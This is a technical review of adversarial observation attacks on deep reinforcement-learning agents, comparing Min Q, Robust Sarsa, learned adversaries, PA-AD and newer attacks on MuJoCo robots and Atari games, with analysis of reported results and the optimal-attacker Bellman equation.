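Agents trained with identical settings can differ greatly in robustness. In the 2021 study, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setup, ranked them by their lowest reward under attack, and reported the median agent. For DDPG in 2020, they used 11 training runs. In their code notes, they ask anyone comparing against their results to train at least 10 agents and report the median instead of the best.

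The reported result is the minimum over attacks, because an attacker can choose the attack, and the median over training runs, because a single run may be lucky or unlucky. Reporting only the best agent would hide how often the training method fails.

The 2021 ranking used random noise, the V-based critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa. Only the median agent was then tested against the learned adversaries. This avoided training thousands of adversaries per setup, but the median agent under the first four attacks may not be the median under a stronger one.

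Some newer studies use fewer runs. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses three training seeds and averages over 20 episodes at each evaluation. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* runs 30 episodes for each of 21 combinations of perturbation type and strength, and reports the average and worst success rates. It reuses the same starting conditions for every method, which reduces chance variation in the comparisons. But with 30 episodes, the standard error of a single success rate can reach 9 percentage points, and picking the worst of 21 rates exaggerates the damage, just as picking the lowest of 30 average rewards does.

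## How much reward do Min Q and Robust Sarsa take away?

On simulated robots, Robust Sarsa has removed between 70% and 95% of the reward of ordinary PPO agents. Min Q is less consistent. Against DDPG agents, it sometimes removes more reward than Robust Sarsa and sometimes removes none. On Atari games, the older attack of Huang and colleagues usually removes more reward than Min Q.

### Robots, games and budgets

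Most of the evidence comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose robots are widely used to test reinforcement-learning agents. The agent observes readings such as joint angles and speeds, with 11 numbers for Hopper, 17 each for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 111 for Ant. The reward for these four robots depends mainly on how fast they move forwards. A robot that moves backwards can get a negative reward, so an attack can remove more than 100% of the reward.

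Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave the attacker a budget of 0.05 on Walker2d, 0.075 on Hopper and 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant, all in normalised units. They averaged each reward over 50 episodes. The example commands for these tests switch off the agent's random sampling of actions, so only the attack and the robot's starting position vary between episodes.

Min Q's Atari results come from Sun and colleagues, who attacked DQN agents on seven games. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, their budgets range from 0.0002 on Pong to 0.001 on Boxing, or about a twentieth to a quarter of one brightness level. They averaged each result over 1000 episodes, so its standard error is about 1/32 of the standard deviation, compared with 1/7 for the robot results.

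### DDPG agents, where both attacks apply

DDPG agents allow the fairest comparison, because they come with a Q critic. Both attacks then minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)) and differ only in whose Q network they use. These are the average rewards of undefended agents in the 2020 experiments of Zhang and colleagues:

| Task | Min Q with the agent's own critic | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2504 | 606 |
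| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 92 |
| Walker2d | 1301 | 959 |
| Ant | 187 | 336 |
| Reacher | −24.35 | −21.74 |

Robust Sarsa lowers reward more than Min Q in three of the five environments, but the difference is clear only in Hopper and InvertedPendulum. In Walker2d, the rewards under Robust Sarsa had a standard deviation of around 1000. If they varied as much under Min Q, the 342-point gap is less than two standard errors. On the same assumption, Min Q's leads in Ant and Reacher are each about two and a half standard errors, which is only suggestive.

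The comparison is also uneven, because Robust Sarsa's figures are the lowest rewards from several critics, whereas Min Q used only the agent's own critic. This makes Min Q's win on Ant seem more impressive. But the true difference may be small, because Zhang and colleagues expect a single default Robust Sarsa critic to reduce the same agent's reward to between 200 and 300.

Ant gives some evidence that an agent's own critic can contain information that a new one lacks. Attacks using the agent's own critic lowered the reward to 187, while those using a new Sarsa critic trained without the smoothness penalty lowered it only to 700. One possible reason is that DDPG adds noise to its actions during learning, so its critic is trained on many actions that the finished agent never takes. On Walker2d, though, the new unpenalised critic lowered the reward further than the agent's own did, to 951 rather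 than 1301.

Neither Min Q nor Robust Sarsa produced the lowest reward on Ant. The agent earned 1487 without an attack, and the lowest reward that Zhang and colleagues list for it under any attack is 142. It already fell in 44% of episodes without an attack, and it fell in every episode under attack.

An evaluator who has both critics should run both attacks. Min Q alone would make the Hopper and InvertedPendulum agents look much safer than they are, and Robust Sarsa alone would miss some of the damage on Ant. The DDPG code of Zhang and colleagues runs the critic attack by default, so someone who tests a DDPG agent without changing the settings gets only the Min Q column of the table.

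### PPO agents

The tables for PPO agents also have a column labelled "critic", for an attack that the 2021 paper credits to Pattanaik and colleagues. This is the V-based attack, so a weak result in that column is not evidence against Min Q. Sun and colleagues leave Min Q out of their PPO tables.

The alternatives to Robust Sarsa on PPO agents are therefore random noise, MAD and the imitator-based Snooping attack. The table gives the average rewards that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021. Half of the attacked agents are ordinary PPO agents, and the other half use an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier observations. None of them was trained to resist attacks.

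| Victim | No attack | Random noise | Snooping | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3167 | 2101 | 2234 | 1410 | 794 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4472 | 3007 | 2786 | 2869 | 1336 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 7117 | 5486 | 1637 | 1836 | 489 |
| PPO, Ant | 5687 | 5261 | 3668 | 1759 | 268 |
| PPO with LSTM, Hopper | 3060 | 2410 | 2234 | 2397 | 811 |
| PPO with LSTM, Walker2d | 2785 | 2578 | 2286 | 2471 | 1259 |
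| PPO with LSTM, HalfCheetah | 5609 | 5395 | 4088 | 4768 | 2899 |
| PPO with LSTM, Ant | 5696 | 5475 | 3723 | 3800 | 1069 |

Robust Sarsa was the most damaging attack on all eight agents. It removed 75% of the ordinary agent's reward on Hopper, 70% on Walker2d, 93% on HalfCheetah and 95% on Ant. The Ant and HalfCheetah agents almost stopped moving and collected a small positive reward for the rest of the episode.

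Each of these figures is the lowest result from 30 critics, while the other attacks had no comparable search. The search can't explain the ranking on the ordinary agents, because picking the lowest of 30 equally strong critics would lower the result by at most about 220 points, and the next-best attack was at least 616 points behind on every task.

Walker2d gives the best evidence that an attack does more damage when it aims for low-valued actions. MAD pushes the agent's action as far as it can from the normal one, yet it left a reward of 2869, statistically indistinguishable from the 3007 left by random noise. With the same budget, Robust Sarsa reduced the reward to 1336. The Walker2d agent could apparently tolerate large errors in its actions unless they were of a particularly harmful kind. In Ant, by contrast, noise removed 7% of the agent's reward and MAD removed 69%, so moving the action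 a long way was enough to do serious harm even without a value function.

Robust Sarsa removed a smaller share of the reward from the LSTM agents than from the ordinary agents. The difference is greatest on HalfCheetah, where the LSTM agent lost 48% and the ordinary agent 93%. But adversaries trained by reinforcement learning reduced the LSTM agent's reward on HalfCheetah to −886, lower than the ordinary agent's −660. That LSTM agent therefore had a weakness that Robust Sarsa mostly failed to exploit, and its smaller loss under Robust Sarsa doesn't show that memory makes an agent more robust.

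The attack may work less well against agents with memory. Its critic estimates Q(s, a) from only the current state and action, but an LSTM agent's future actions also depend on what it observed earlier. The same state and action can therefore have different values, and the critic can only learn their average. A critic with memory might do better.

In the 2020 experiments, Robust Sarsa removed 75% to 80% of the reward of ordinary PPO agents on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. It was the strongest of five attacks on Walker2d. On Hopper and Humanoid, the strongest attack left rewards of 733 and 884 respectively, compared with 779 and 1036 for Robust Sarsa.

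### Min Q on Atari games

Sun and colleagues compared Min Q with other attacks on DQN agents. The "best-action" attack in the table is Huang and colleagues' one-step attack. Korkmaz's 2020 version with momentum takes ten steps and carries part of each step's direction over to the next.

| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Best-action | Best-action with momentum | Min Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
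| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 95 | 53 | 52 | 88 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | 15 | −10 | −14 | 14 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 36,074 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 22 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 5,718 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 869 | 819 | 775 | 938 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 130 | 30 | 26 | 88 |

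Min Q was the strongest of these attacks only on RoadRunner. On the other six games it lost even to the one-step best-action attack, which needs far less computation, and on Seaquest and Alien it lost to MAD as well. (A learned adversary that Sun and colleagues introduced did more damage than all of them on every game.)

This is the reverse of what Pattanaik and colleagues found on cart-pole and mountain car, where their attack beat that of Huang and colleagues. The number of actions may explain part of the reversal. Cart-pole has only two actions, so making the best action less likely is the same as making the worst one more likely, and the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction. Min Q's advantage on cart-pole must therefore have come from something other than aiming at the worst action, such as the check on candidates.

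An Atari game can have as many as 18 actions, and a budget of a small fraction of one brightness level may often be too small to make the agent choose the worst one. The best-action attack only has to make the agent choose any action other than its preferred one. If this explains the gap, Min Q should catch up as the budget grows and it can force the worst action more often.

The check on candidates would reduce this problem, because it lets the attacker choose a less harmful action that it can make the agent take. Sun and colleagues report that they followed the published gradient attack but don't specify whether they kept the check.

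On RoadRunner, where Min Q does reach its targets, the average score is 5,765. The standard deviation is 12,331, more than twice the average, so the outcomes must be very uneven. An agent that scored nothing in about 82% of episodes and around 32,000 in the rest would produce these two numbers. The real distribution is surely less simple, but the attack seems to have either ruined an episode almost completely or left much of the score intact.

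Sun and colleagues also attacked agents trained with A2C, which like PPO produces an actor and a V critic, on six games. Min Q doesn't apply to these agents, and they left out Robust Sarsa because it is designed for continuous actions, so the comparison includes no attack that tries to make the agent choose low-valued actions. Robust Sarsa's smoothness penalty makes no sense for discrete actions, because there are no slight changes to an action. But ordinary Sarsa works with discrete actions, so an attacker could train a Q network for an A2C agent from recorded games and use it for Min Q.

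### One natural reward, two Robust Sarsa results

Repeated measurements of the same attack on the ordinary Hopper agent agree well, with rewards of 779 in 2020 and 794 in 2021. Results for the released PPO agent for Ant vary more. *ATLA robust RL*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, lists expected rewards of about 1500 under MAD and roughly 3000 under Snooping, whereas the 2021 paper reports 1759 and 3668. Differences of a few hundred points are evidently not unusual, especially for Snooping, because each user trains a new imitator.

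The results differ much more for one defended agent on Walker2d. It was trained with SA-PPO, and both papers report attacks on it with a budget of 0.05.

| SA-PPO agent on Walker2d | 2020 paper | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4487 ± 61 | 4487 ± 61 |
| Robust Sarsa | 2168 | 3808 |
| Lowest reward under any attack | 2076 | 2908 |

According to the 2020 paper, Robust Sarsa removes 52% of this agent's reward. According to the 2021 paper, it removes 15%.

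The natural rewards match even more closely than the table shows, since both are 4486.6 to one decimal place. This suggests that the two papers tested the same agent, but two separate tests of the same agent would agree to the first decimal less than 1% of the time. With a standard deviation of 61, an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of nearly 9 points, so the two averages would typically differ by about 10 points. Therefore, either both tests used the same random starting conditions, or the 2021 paper reused the earlier figure.

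If the same agent was tested both times from the same starting conditions, the attack must have been weaker in 2021. Zhang and colleagues used the same 30 settings in both years, so a less thorough search can't explain the difference. The critics may have been worse by chance, because each one starts from random weights. But that wouldn't explain why the two papers also report different results for random noise, which involves no training and no settings beyond the budget. Some other part of the test must have changed, such as the code that applies the perturbations, or whether the agent samples its actions while under attack.

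Alternatively, the 2021 paper may have kept the old natural reward and run the attacks on a different SA-PPO agent. The team replaced at least the ordinary PPO agent on Walker2d, whose natural reward is 4620 in the first paper and 4472 in the second. This would also explain the SA-PPO agent's unexpectedly high rewards under random noise and the V-based attack in 2021, both around 4870. If the attacked agent earned about 4870 without an attack, neither perturbation raised its reward.

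The SA-PPO result on Ant counts against this. That agent also scored higher under noise than without it, and the 2020 paper had no PPO agent on Ant whose natural reward could have been reused. Whatever raised the score on Ant might also have raised the one on Walker2d.

The 2021 agent is public, so running it for 50 episodes without an attack would largely settle the matter. An average reward near 4487 would suggest that the attack or the test code changed between the papers, while one near 4870 would suggest that the natural reward came from another agent.

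Whether the agent is the same affects how much to trust the 2021 evaluation. If it is, 30 Robust Sarsa critics and at least 100 learned adversaries all failed to match an attack that had lowered its reward to 2076 a year earlier, and the 2021 figure of 2908 would be a poor estimate of the worst case. That figure is probably too high either way, since Sun and colleagues later reported 1042 for an agent with the same listed results.

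At least some entries in these large tables are probably mistakes, perhaps from copying. The 2021 paper gives the same Snooping result on Hopper, 2234 ± 1103, for the ordinary PPO agent and the LSTM agent, although these are different networks with different natural rewards. For two agents trained against a critic-based attack, one on Walker2d and one on Ant, the reward under the V-based attack has the same mean and standard deviation as the natural reward.

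The rows headed "Strongest Attack" in the code notes of Zhang and colleagues can also mislead, because they contain only the results of learned adversaries. For the most robust agent on Walker2d, that row gives 3663, but the paper reports 3239 under Robust Sarsa. A reader who relied on the label would overestimate the agent's worst-case reward by more than 400 points.

The PPO tables of Sun and colleagues give the same averages as the 2021 paper for random noise, MAD and Robust Sarsa on every ordinary and SA-PPO agent, including the 3808 on Walker2d. New tests would not have produced identical averages, so these are almost certainly the 2021 results reprinted, with both reports of the 3808 coming from one set of episodes. Sun and colleagues credit the attacked agents to the 2020 paper, but their ordinary Walker2d agent has the same natural reward as the one in the 2021 paper. The 2168 still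 has no independent check.

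## Is the lowest-valued action at each step the most damaging choice?

The lowest-valued action is not necessarily the most damaging, even if the attacker knows the Q function exactly. A Q value is the return expected if the victim acts normally after the chosen action, but the attacker keeps falsifying observations. An action that looks fairly harmless can lead to a state where the next false observation is disastrous.

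### A trap one step away

Take a game without discounting, in which the victim starts in state S and the attacker can trigger any of three actions:

- The normal action has a return of 10.
- Action b ends the game with a return of 6.
- Action c earns nothing itself and leads to state T. There the victim normally earns 8 and the game ends, but a false observation can trick it into an action worth −100.

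The Q values in S are therefore 10, 6 and 8. Min Q makes the victim take b, and the victim finishes with 6. An attacker that plans ahead makes the victim take c and then springs the trap, and the victim finishes with −100. Min Q would also spring the trap if the victim reached T, but its choice of b in S prevents that. A larger penalty in the trap would widen the gap between the two attacks without changing any Q value in S.

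Sun and colleagues call attacks like Min Q "myopic" and prove that minimising Q can miss the strongest attack. One of their constructions has the odd consequence that an attacker can do more damage after the victim takes the higher-valued action. In an example with made-up numbers, a victim enters one of two rooms and then picks one of two prizes, which are worth 10 and −10 in the first room and 7 and 6 in the second. The victim picks the better prize with probability 0.9, so the rooms are worth 8 and 6.9. Min Q would steer the victim into the second room, but an attacker who can lower that probability to 0.7 reduces the first room's value to 4 and the second's only to 6.7.

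Min Q pushes the victim towards the second room, because its action value is 6.9 and the first room's is 8. The strongest attacker pushes the victim towards the first room, which it already prefers. Suppose the victim normally enters the first room with probability 0.8 and the attacker can change this by up to 0.2. Min Q lowers the probability to 0.6, which gives the victim an expected return of 5.08, while the strongest attack raises it to 1 and reduces the expected return to 4.

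### The strongest attacker's equation

To plan ahead, an attacker has to value each next state by what the victim will earn there under continued attack. Let Ṽ*(s) be the lowest value to which any attacker can reduce a fixed victim in state s. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that it satisfies

Ṽ*(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ*(s′) ].

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Exact Min Q minimises the same expression, but with the victim's normal value V(s′) in place of Ṽ*(s′).

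We can also use the equation to compute Ṽ* by putting any estimate of the values into the right-hand side, using the result as the next estimate, and repeating. With γ below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to Ṽ*. The game above has no discounting, but it ends after at most two moves, so two rounds are enough. Starting from the normal values of 10 for S and 8 for T, the first round gives 6 for S and −100 for T, and the second gives −100 for both.

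A lemma from the same paper turns the search for the strongest attack into an ordinary decision problem. The victim's policy is fixed, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment:

- The attacker's state is the true state s.
- The attacker's action is the observation ŝ that it shows.
- The next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).
- The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Showing an observation outside B(s) incurs a large penalty.

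The best policy in this problem is the strongest attack on the original victim. Under mild conditions, at least one best policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so the attacker gains nothing from randomness or from remembering earlier steps. This holds only if the victim has no memory either, so Zhang and colleagues (2021) used attackers with an LSTM against LSTM victims.

The 2021 study also solves a small grid world this way. Without an attack, the victim follows the best route from a table and reaches a target worth +1. The attacker may show it any of the four neighbouring cells instead of its true one. The strongest attacker makes the victim step repeatedly into a trap worth −1. The reported return is −∞, which must be the undiscounted total, since the return could not fall below −10 with the stated discount factor of 0.9. The victim uses no neural network, so its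 weakness comes from trusting its observations completely rather than from network errors.

### Min Q is one step of policy improvement

The lemma also makes it possible to say exactly how good Min Q is. In the attacker's problem, one available policy is to do nothing and always show the true state, which leaves the victim with V(s). Suppose the attacker shows ŝ once and the truth from then on. The victim's expected return is then

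Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a).

In every state, exact Min Q picks the ŝ that minimises this value. That is the attacker's best choice if it does nothing from the next step on. Replacing each of the do-nothing attacker's decisions in this way is called a policy improvement step in reinforcement learning.

Such a step can't make the attack worse than doing nothing. Let ν₁ be the Min Q attacker. Since the true state is always a permitted observation,

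Σₐ π(a | ν₁(s)) Q(s, a) ≤ Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a) = V(s).

So attacking for one step doesn't raise the victim's expected return. The same inequality holds in whichever state comes next, so continuing the attack for a second step doesn't raise it either. Repeating this argument for each further step gives Ṽ(s) ≤ V(s) in every state for an attack that never stops.

The victim can still do well in a single episode by chance, and the argument holds only if the Q values and the search are exact. It doesn't apply to the V-based attacks that raised some victims' rewards, because those attacks minimise a different quantity.

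An attacker can then repeat the improvement. The new Q function has to measure the return when the victim takes action a in state s and faces ν₁ from the next step on:

Q̃(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | ν₁(s′)) Q̃(s′, a′) ].

In the example, ν₁ already triggers the trap in T, so the value of action c in S drops from 8 to −100. An attacker that minimises the new Q values therefore chooses c, and the attack is now optimal.

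The same procedure works for any problem with finitely many states and observations. There are only finitely many deterministic attackers, and each round either improves the attacker or changes nothing, so the procedure eventually stops. When a round changes nothing, the values satisfy the strongest attacker's equation, so the attacker is optimal.

The same procedure could be used beyond small tables. With Robust Sarsa, an attacker could record the victim under the current attack, fit a new critic to that record and attack again. The second record would probably also contain more falls, which are rare in a record of a well-trained robot. But the guarantee no longer holds with neural networks, because errors in the critic can make the attack weaker than in the previous round.

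### Learning the attack by trial and error

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues took a more direct route and solved the attacker's decision problem with deep reinforcement learning. At each time step, their method does the following:

1. An attacker network reads the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ.
2. The method clips s + Δ to the permitted set B(s) and shows the result to the victim.
3. The victim acts, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state.
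4. The attacker receives −r.

After each batch of steps, PPO updates the attacker network to collect more of this reversed reward. Zhang and colleagues call the result the "optimal" attack, in quotation marks because a trained network may fall short of the optimum. Other papers, such as *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), call it SA-RL.

Training this adversary doesn't require the victim's weights, gradients or critic, but the victim has to be run under attack for many episodes, whereas Robust Sarsa learns from the victim's normal behaviour.

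Planning ahead helped the attacker most on two robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. On Ant, the learned adversary lowered an ordinary PPO agent's reward to −872, compared with 268 under Robust Sarsa. On HalfCheetah, the figures were −660 and 489. The learned adversary made these robots move backwards instead of merely stopping them. This fits the theory, because a Robust Sarsa critic values each action as if the robot will run forwards again afterwards, so its values include very little of the damage done when the attacker keeps the robot moving backwards.

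Both gaps are more than ten standard errors, so reporting the lowest of many results doesn't explain them. On Hopper and Walker2d the learned adversary also did more damage, but by at most 250 points.

In the 2021 study's tests of seven kinds of agent on each of the four robots, Robust Sarsa gave a lower reward than the learned attack for five of the 28 agents. Three of the five were on Walker2d and two on HalfCheetah, and four of them had trained alongside a learned adversary. An optimal attack would reduce reward at least as much as Robust Sarsa, so either training did not find the optimal attack for these five agents or chance reversed the order. Chance is a serious possibility because every gap is smaller than three standard errors.

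The learned adversary also takes a lot of computation to train. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries per victim, each with a full reinforcement-learning run. The runs differed in their learning rates, the schedules for lowering those rates, and the rewards for exploration.

### A director and an actor

The attacker network has to output one number for each of the victim's input values, or 28,224 numbers for a typical Atari agent. Trial and error in so many dimensions is hopeless in practice, because nearly every random perturbation has almost no effect and gives the attacker no information about what to change.

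Sun and colleagues avoid this with an attack called PA-AD, short for policy adversarial actor director. The director is a network that takes the true state as input and selects what the victim should do. The actor (unrelated to the actor network in DDPG or PPO) is an ordinary gradient search for an observation that makes the victim do it. Only the director is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is again −r.

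What the director outputs depends on the victim:

- For a greedy DQN agent, it names one of the available actions, of which an Atari game has at most 18.
- For a robot, it names a motor command, and the actor minimises the distance between this command and π(ŝ).
- For an agent that samples from a list of actions, it gives a direction in which to shift the probabilities, such as away from the first action and towards the third. The actor pushes the probabilities as far as it can in that direction.

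Both PA-AD and the discrete version of Min Q steer the victim towards a target action. Min Q always takes its target from the Q values, while PA-AD's director learns from experience which targets cause damage later. In the game with the trap, the director would learn to choose action c as the target in state S. It also learns what happens when the victim can't be made to take the target action, because its reward depends on the action the victim actually takes.

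Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director produces the strongest possible attack. For a greedy victim, this holds because an exact actor finds a permitted observation that triggers the director's chosen action whenever one exists, so the director has the same options as an attacker who picks observations directly. The proof assumes an exact actor, but in the experiments the actor takes a single sign-gradient step, and the director is a trained network that may be far from the best one.

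On Atari, the smaller search made all the difference. Both kinds of attacker trained for 5 million frames against each DQN agent:

| Game | No attack | Min Q | Learned adversary (SA-RL) | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
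| Alien | 1,623 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 88 | 202 | 0 |

SA-RL also has an optimal formulation, but it did less damage than Min Q on every game, and not much more than random noise. SA-RL's attacker can plan ahead in principle but couldn't learn to do so in practice, while Min Q is short-sighted but has a good gradient to follow.

PA-AD's lead over the best of the older attacks varies. On Seaquest, the best-action attack with momentum left the agent with a score of 2,337, which is statistically the same as PA-AD's 2,304, so looking ahead may not have added much there.

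PA-AD also starts from a better position than SA-RL, which has to learn everything from scratch. From the first step of training, PA-AD's actor pushes the victim's policy as far as it can, so even an untrained director does some harm. In the learning curves for Ant, the victim's reward is already well below normal when training begins. The actor needs gradients from the victim's network, so the attack requires access to it.

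### Copying a policy that fails on purpose

Qiaoben and colleagues also separate the planning from the perturbation, but in their method the planner never meets the victim. Their attack has two stages:

1. Train a new agent in the same environment with the reward reversed. The result is a "deceptive policy" π⁻ that earns as little as possible when it has full control of its actions.
2. At each step of the attack, search for an observation that makes the victim behave like the deceptive policy:

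   ŝ = argmin over ŝ ∈ B(s) of KL(π(· | ŝ) ‖ π⁻(· | s)).

They describe Min Q and Robust Sarsa as pessimistic about the attacker's power, because both assume that Q values under attack are close to the normal ones. Their own method makes the "optimistic" assumption that these values are close to those of the worst policy.

The deceptive policy assumes full control of the victim's actions, so it can do worse than Min Q when the budget is small. In the game with the trap, suppose that no permitted observation in state T triggers the −100 action. The deceptive policy still heads for T because it assumes it can take that action. The attacker triggers action c to reach T but cannot trigger the −100 action there, so the victim earns 8. Min Q would have held the victim to 6. The strongest attacker's equation gives the right choice in both cases, because its minimum in T covers only the observations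 that the budget allows.

The Atari results show a similar pattern. Qiaoben and colleagues compared their attack with a critic-based attack credited to Pattanaik and colleagues. For a DQN agent, that attack is presumably Min Q. The comparison used the same budget for both attacks, first with one gradient step and then with ten.

| DQN victim | No attack | Critic, 1 step | Two-stage, 1 step | Critic, 10 steps | Two-stage, 10 steps |
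|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402 | 193 | 194 | 158 | 14 |
| SpaceInvaders | 509 | 101 | 47 | 96 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 134 | 308 | 150 | 7 |

The two-stage attack wins easily with ten search steps, but with one it ties on Qbert and loses on BeamRider. A long plan to harm the victim probably works only if the victim takes the planned actions most of the time, and a weak search can't ensure that. Each average comes from only five episodes, so the BeamRider reversal is suggestive at best.

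### Which far-sighted attack is strongest?

The next table gives the rewards of ordinary PPO agents on the four robots. Sun and colleagues compare PA-AD with the 2021 figures for the learned adversary. Qiaoben and colleagues reran the learned adversary for their own comparison.

| Robot | Learned adversary, 2021 | PA-AD | Learned adversary, rerun | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 160 | 637 | 112 |
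| Walker2d | 1086 | 804 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −356 | −658 | −315 |
| Ant | −872 | −2580 | −493 | −841 |

The two halves of the table use slightly different budgets on Hopper and very different ones on Walker2d, where Qiaoben and colleagues allowed 0.15 instead of 0.05. The −30 on Walker2d therefore doesn't show that the two-stage attack is stronger than PA-AD. On Ant the budgets match, and PA-AD did far more damage than any other attack. The two-stage attack beat the rerun adversary on Ant, but the rerun was weaker than the 2021 original, which the two-stage attack would only have tied.

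HalfCheetah is the exception for both newer attacks. The plain learned adversary did about 300 points more damage than PA-AD, a gap of more than five standard errors. HalfCheetah has only 17 input numbers, so searching over observations directly is manageable. The amount of search also differs, since the 2021 figures are the lowest from 100 to 200 adversaries and the PA-AD figures are the lowest from 50. Qiaoben and colleagues reported the median of five deceptive policies, which puts their attack at a disadvantage.

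Another attack beat PA-AD despite its optimality theorem, and the learned adversary was beaten on the other three robots despite its own. Even a far-sighted attack can do much less damage than the worst case. On Ant, the SA-PPO agent kept a reward of 2511 under the best learned adversary of 2021, but PA-AD lowered it to −1296.

### Spending the budget where it matters

In several attacks from 2025 and 2026, the attacker still plans ahead but uses its budget differently or learns from a different source.

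How the attacker divides the budget matters only when the sensor readings share it. If each reading may change by up to ε, the attacker can change all of them by the full ε at once. But if ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, a change to one reading leaves less for the others. On Ant, an attacker could change a single reading by the full ε, but spreading the perturbation evenly over all 111 readings changes each by less than a tenth of that.

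*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a four-wheeled robot that drives to a goal past hazards. The robot strayed a little but still reached the goal when the perturbation was spread evenly over its sensors. When the same perturbation budget was concentrated on its readings of what was in front of it, the robot ran into hazards and never arrived.

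A simple way to choose the important readings is to use the policy's gradients to find the ones that affect the action most. The same paper argues that a large change in the action may not reduce the reward much, which is also the weakness of the MAD attack. Its method, STAR, instead learns a soft mask, a set of weights that shrinks the perturbation on unimportant readings. A second objective rewards the attacker for high mutual information between its perturbations, the states and the victim's actions. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This objective is meant to drive the victim through a wide range of states, including ones where it is vulnerable. In the game with the trap, this could help an attacker discover T.

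*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes AGMR, an attack that also learns which readings to perturb. AGMR did more damage at every budget tested than two gradient attacks that treat all readings alike, with the clearest lead at moderate and high budgets. Those two attacks don't plan ahead, so the comparison doesn't show how much of AGMR's advantage comes from selecting readings and how much comes from learning over whole episodes.

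### Learning from recorded attacks

A different approach learns from a record of earlier attacks. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on recorded episodes in which someone was already perturbing the victim. For each recorded perturbation δ, they estimate an advantage,

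A = Q(s, a, δ) − V(s, a),

which measures how much more the perturbation helps the attacker than a baseline for the same situation. Here both Q and V count the attacker's success, and both come from episodes under attack. Future attacks are therefore part of the estimate, as they are when an attacker re-estimates Q in the policy-improvement scheme. The training of V penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which pushes V towards the best result in the record.

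Estimates for unfamiliar states can be wildly too high, so He and colleagues compress the advantage:

Ã = A / (1 + λ|A|).

With λ = 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09, 10 becomes 0.91, and 1000 becomes 0.999. Small advantages barely change, and a single extreme estimate can't dominate. During an attack, one network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer outputs a perturbation to match it. This takes 1.5 to 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 4.3 to 9.6 for the gradient-based baseline.

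The transformer also reads the states, actions and perturbations from three windows of recent history, which are 5, 10 and 20 steps long by default. He and colleagues argue that earlier attacks are weaker because they ignore their own past perturbations. The lemma on the attacker's decision problem gives a reason to doubt this, because it implies that memory can't improve the best possible attack when the victim has no memory and the attacker sees the full true state. History might still make a good attack easier to learn, or make up for information missing from the current screen.

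On the Atari game Breakout, their attack lowered a PPO agent's score from 427 to 7, while PA-AD lowered it only to 66. On Pong, their attack produced the lowest score for eight of the twelve defended agents they tested. They report an overall gain of about 3% over earlier attacks that learn from rewards, much smaller than the gain over PA-AD on Breakout.

The PA-AD baseline looks weak in these tests. On Breakout it did less damage than a simple gradient attack against all four victims, whereas Sun and colleagues found it stronger than such attacks on every Atari game they tried, including Breakout. A better-trained director might have closed much of the gap.

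A simulated football game provides more persuasive evidence of planning. Gradient attacks often made the player lose control of the ball. The transformer's attack tended to make the player pass to an opponent, which helps the other team score.

The quality of the recorded episodes limits how much damage this method can do. He et al. trained it on three sets of 20,000 episodes each. In the best set, a gradient attack had already removed more than 80% of the victim's reward. After training on that set, the method cut a DQN agent's score on Qbert from 17,891 to 237. After training on episodes with random perturbations, it cut the Qbert score only to 5,021 and barely worked on Seaquest, where the DQN agent's score fell from 2,385 to 2,326.

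## What changes when the value function measures safety costs or a team's return?

An attacker can search for a harmful observation in the same way using a different value function. To make a robot break a safety limit, the attacker maximises the expected cost of unsafe behaviour or, less obviously, the expected reward. To make a team fail, the attacker looks for the joint action with the lowest value to the team.

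### Raising the reward to break a safety limit

In safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. It must earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost below a limit κ. Each action therefore has two values, Q_r for reward and Q_c for cost. Liu and colleagues attack such agents in two ways:

- The maximum-cost attacker shows the observation in B(s) that maximises Q_c(s, π(ŝ)).
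- The maximum-reward attacker shows the observation that maximises Q_r(s, π(ŝ)), which is Min Q with the sign reversed.

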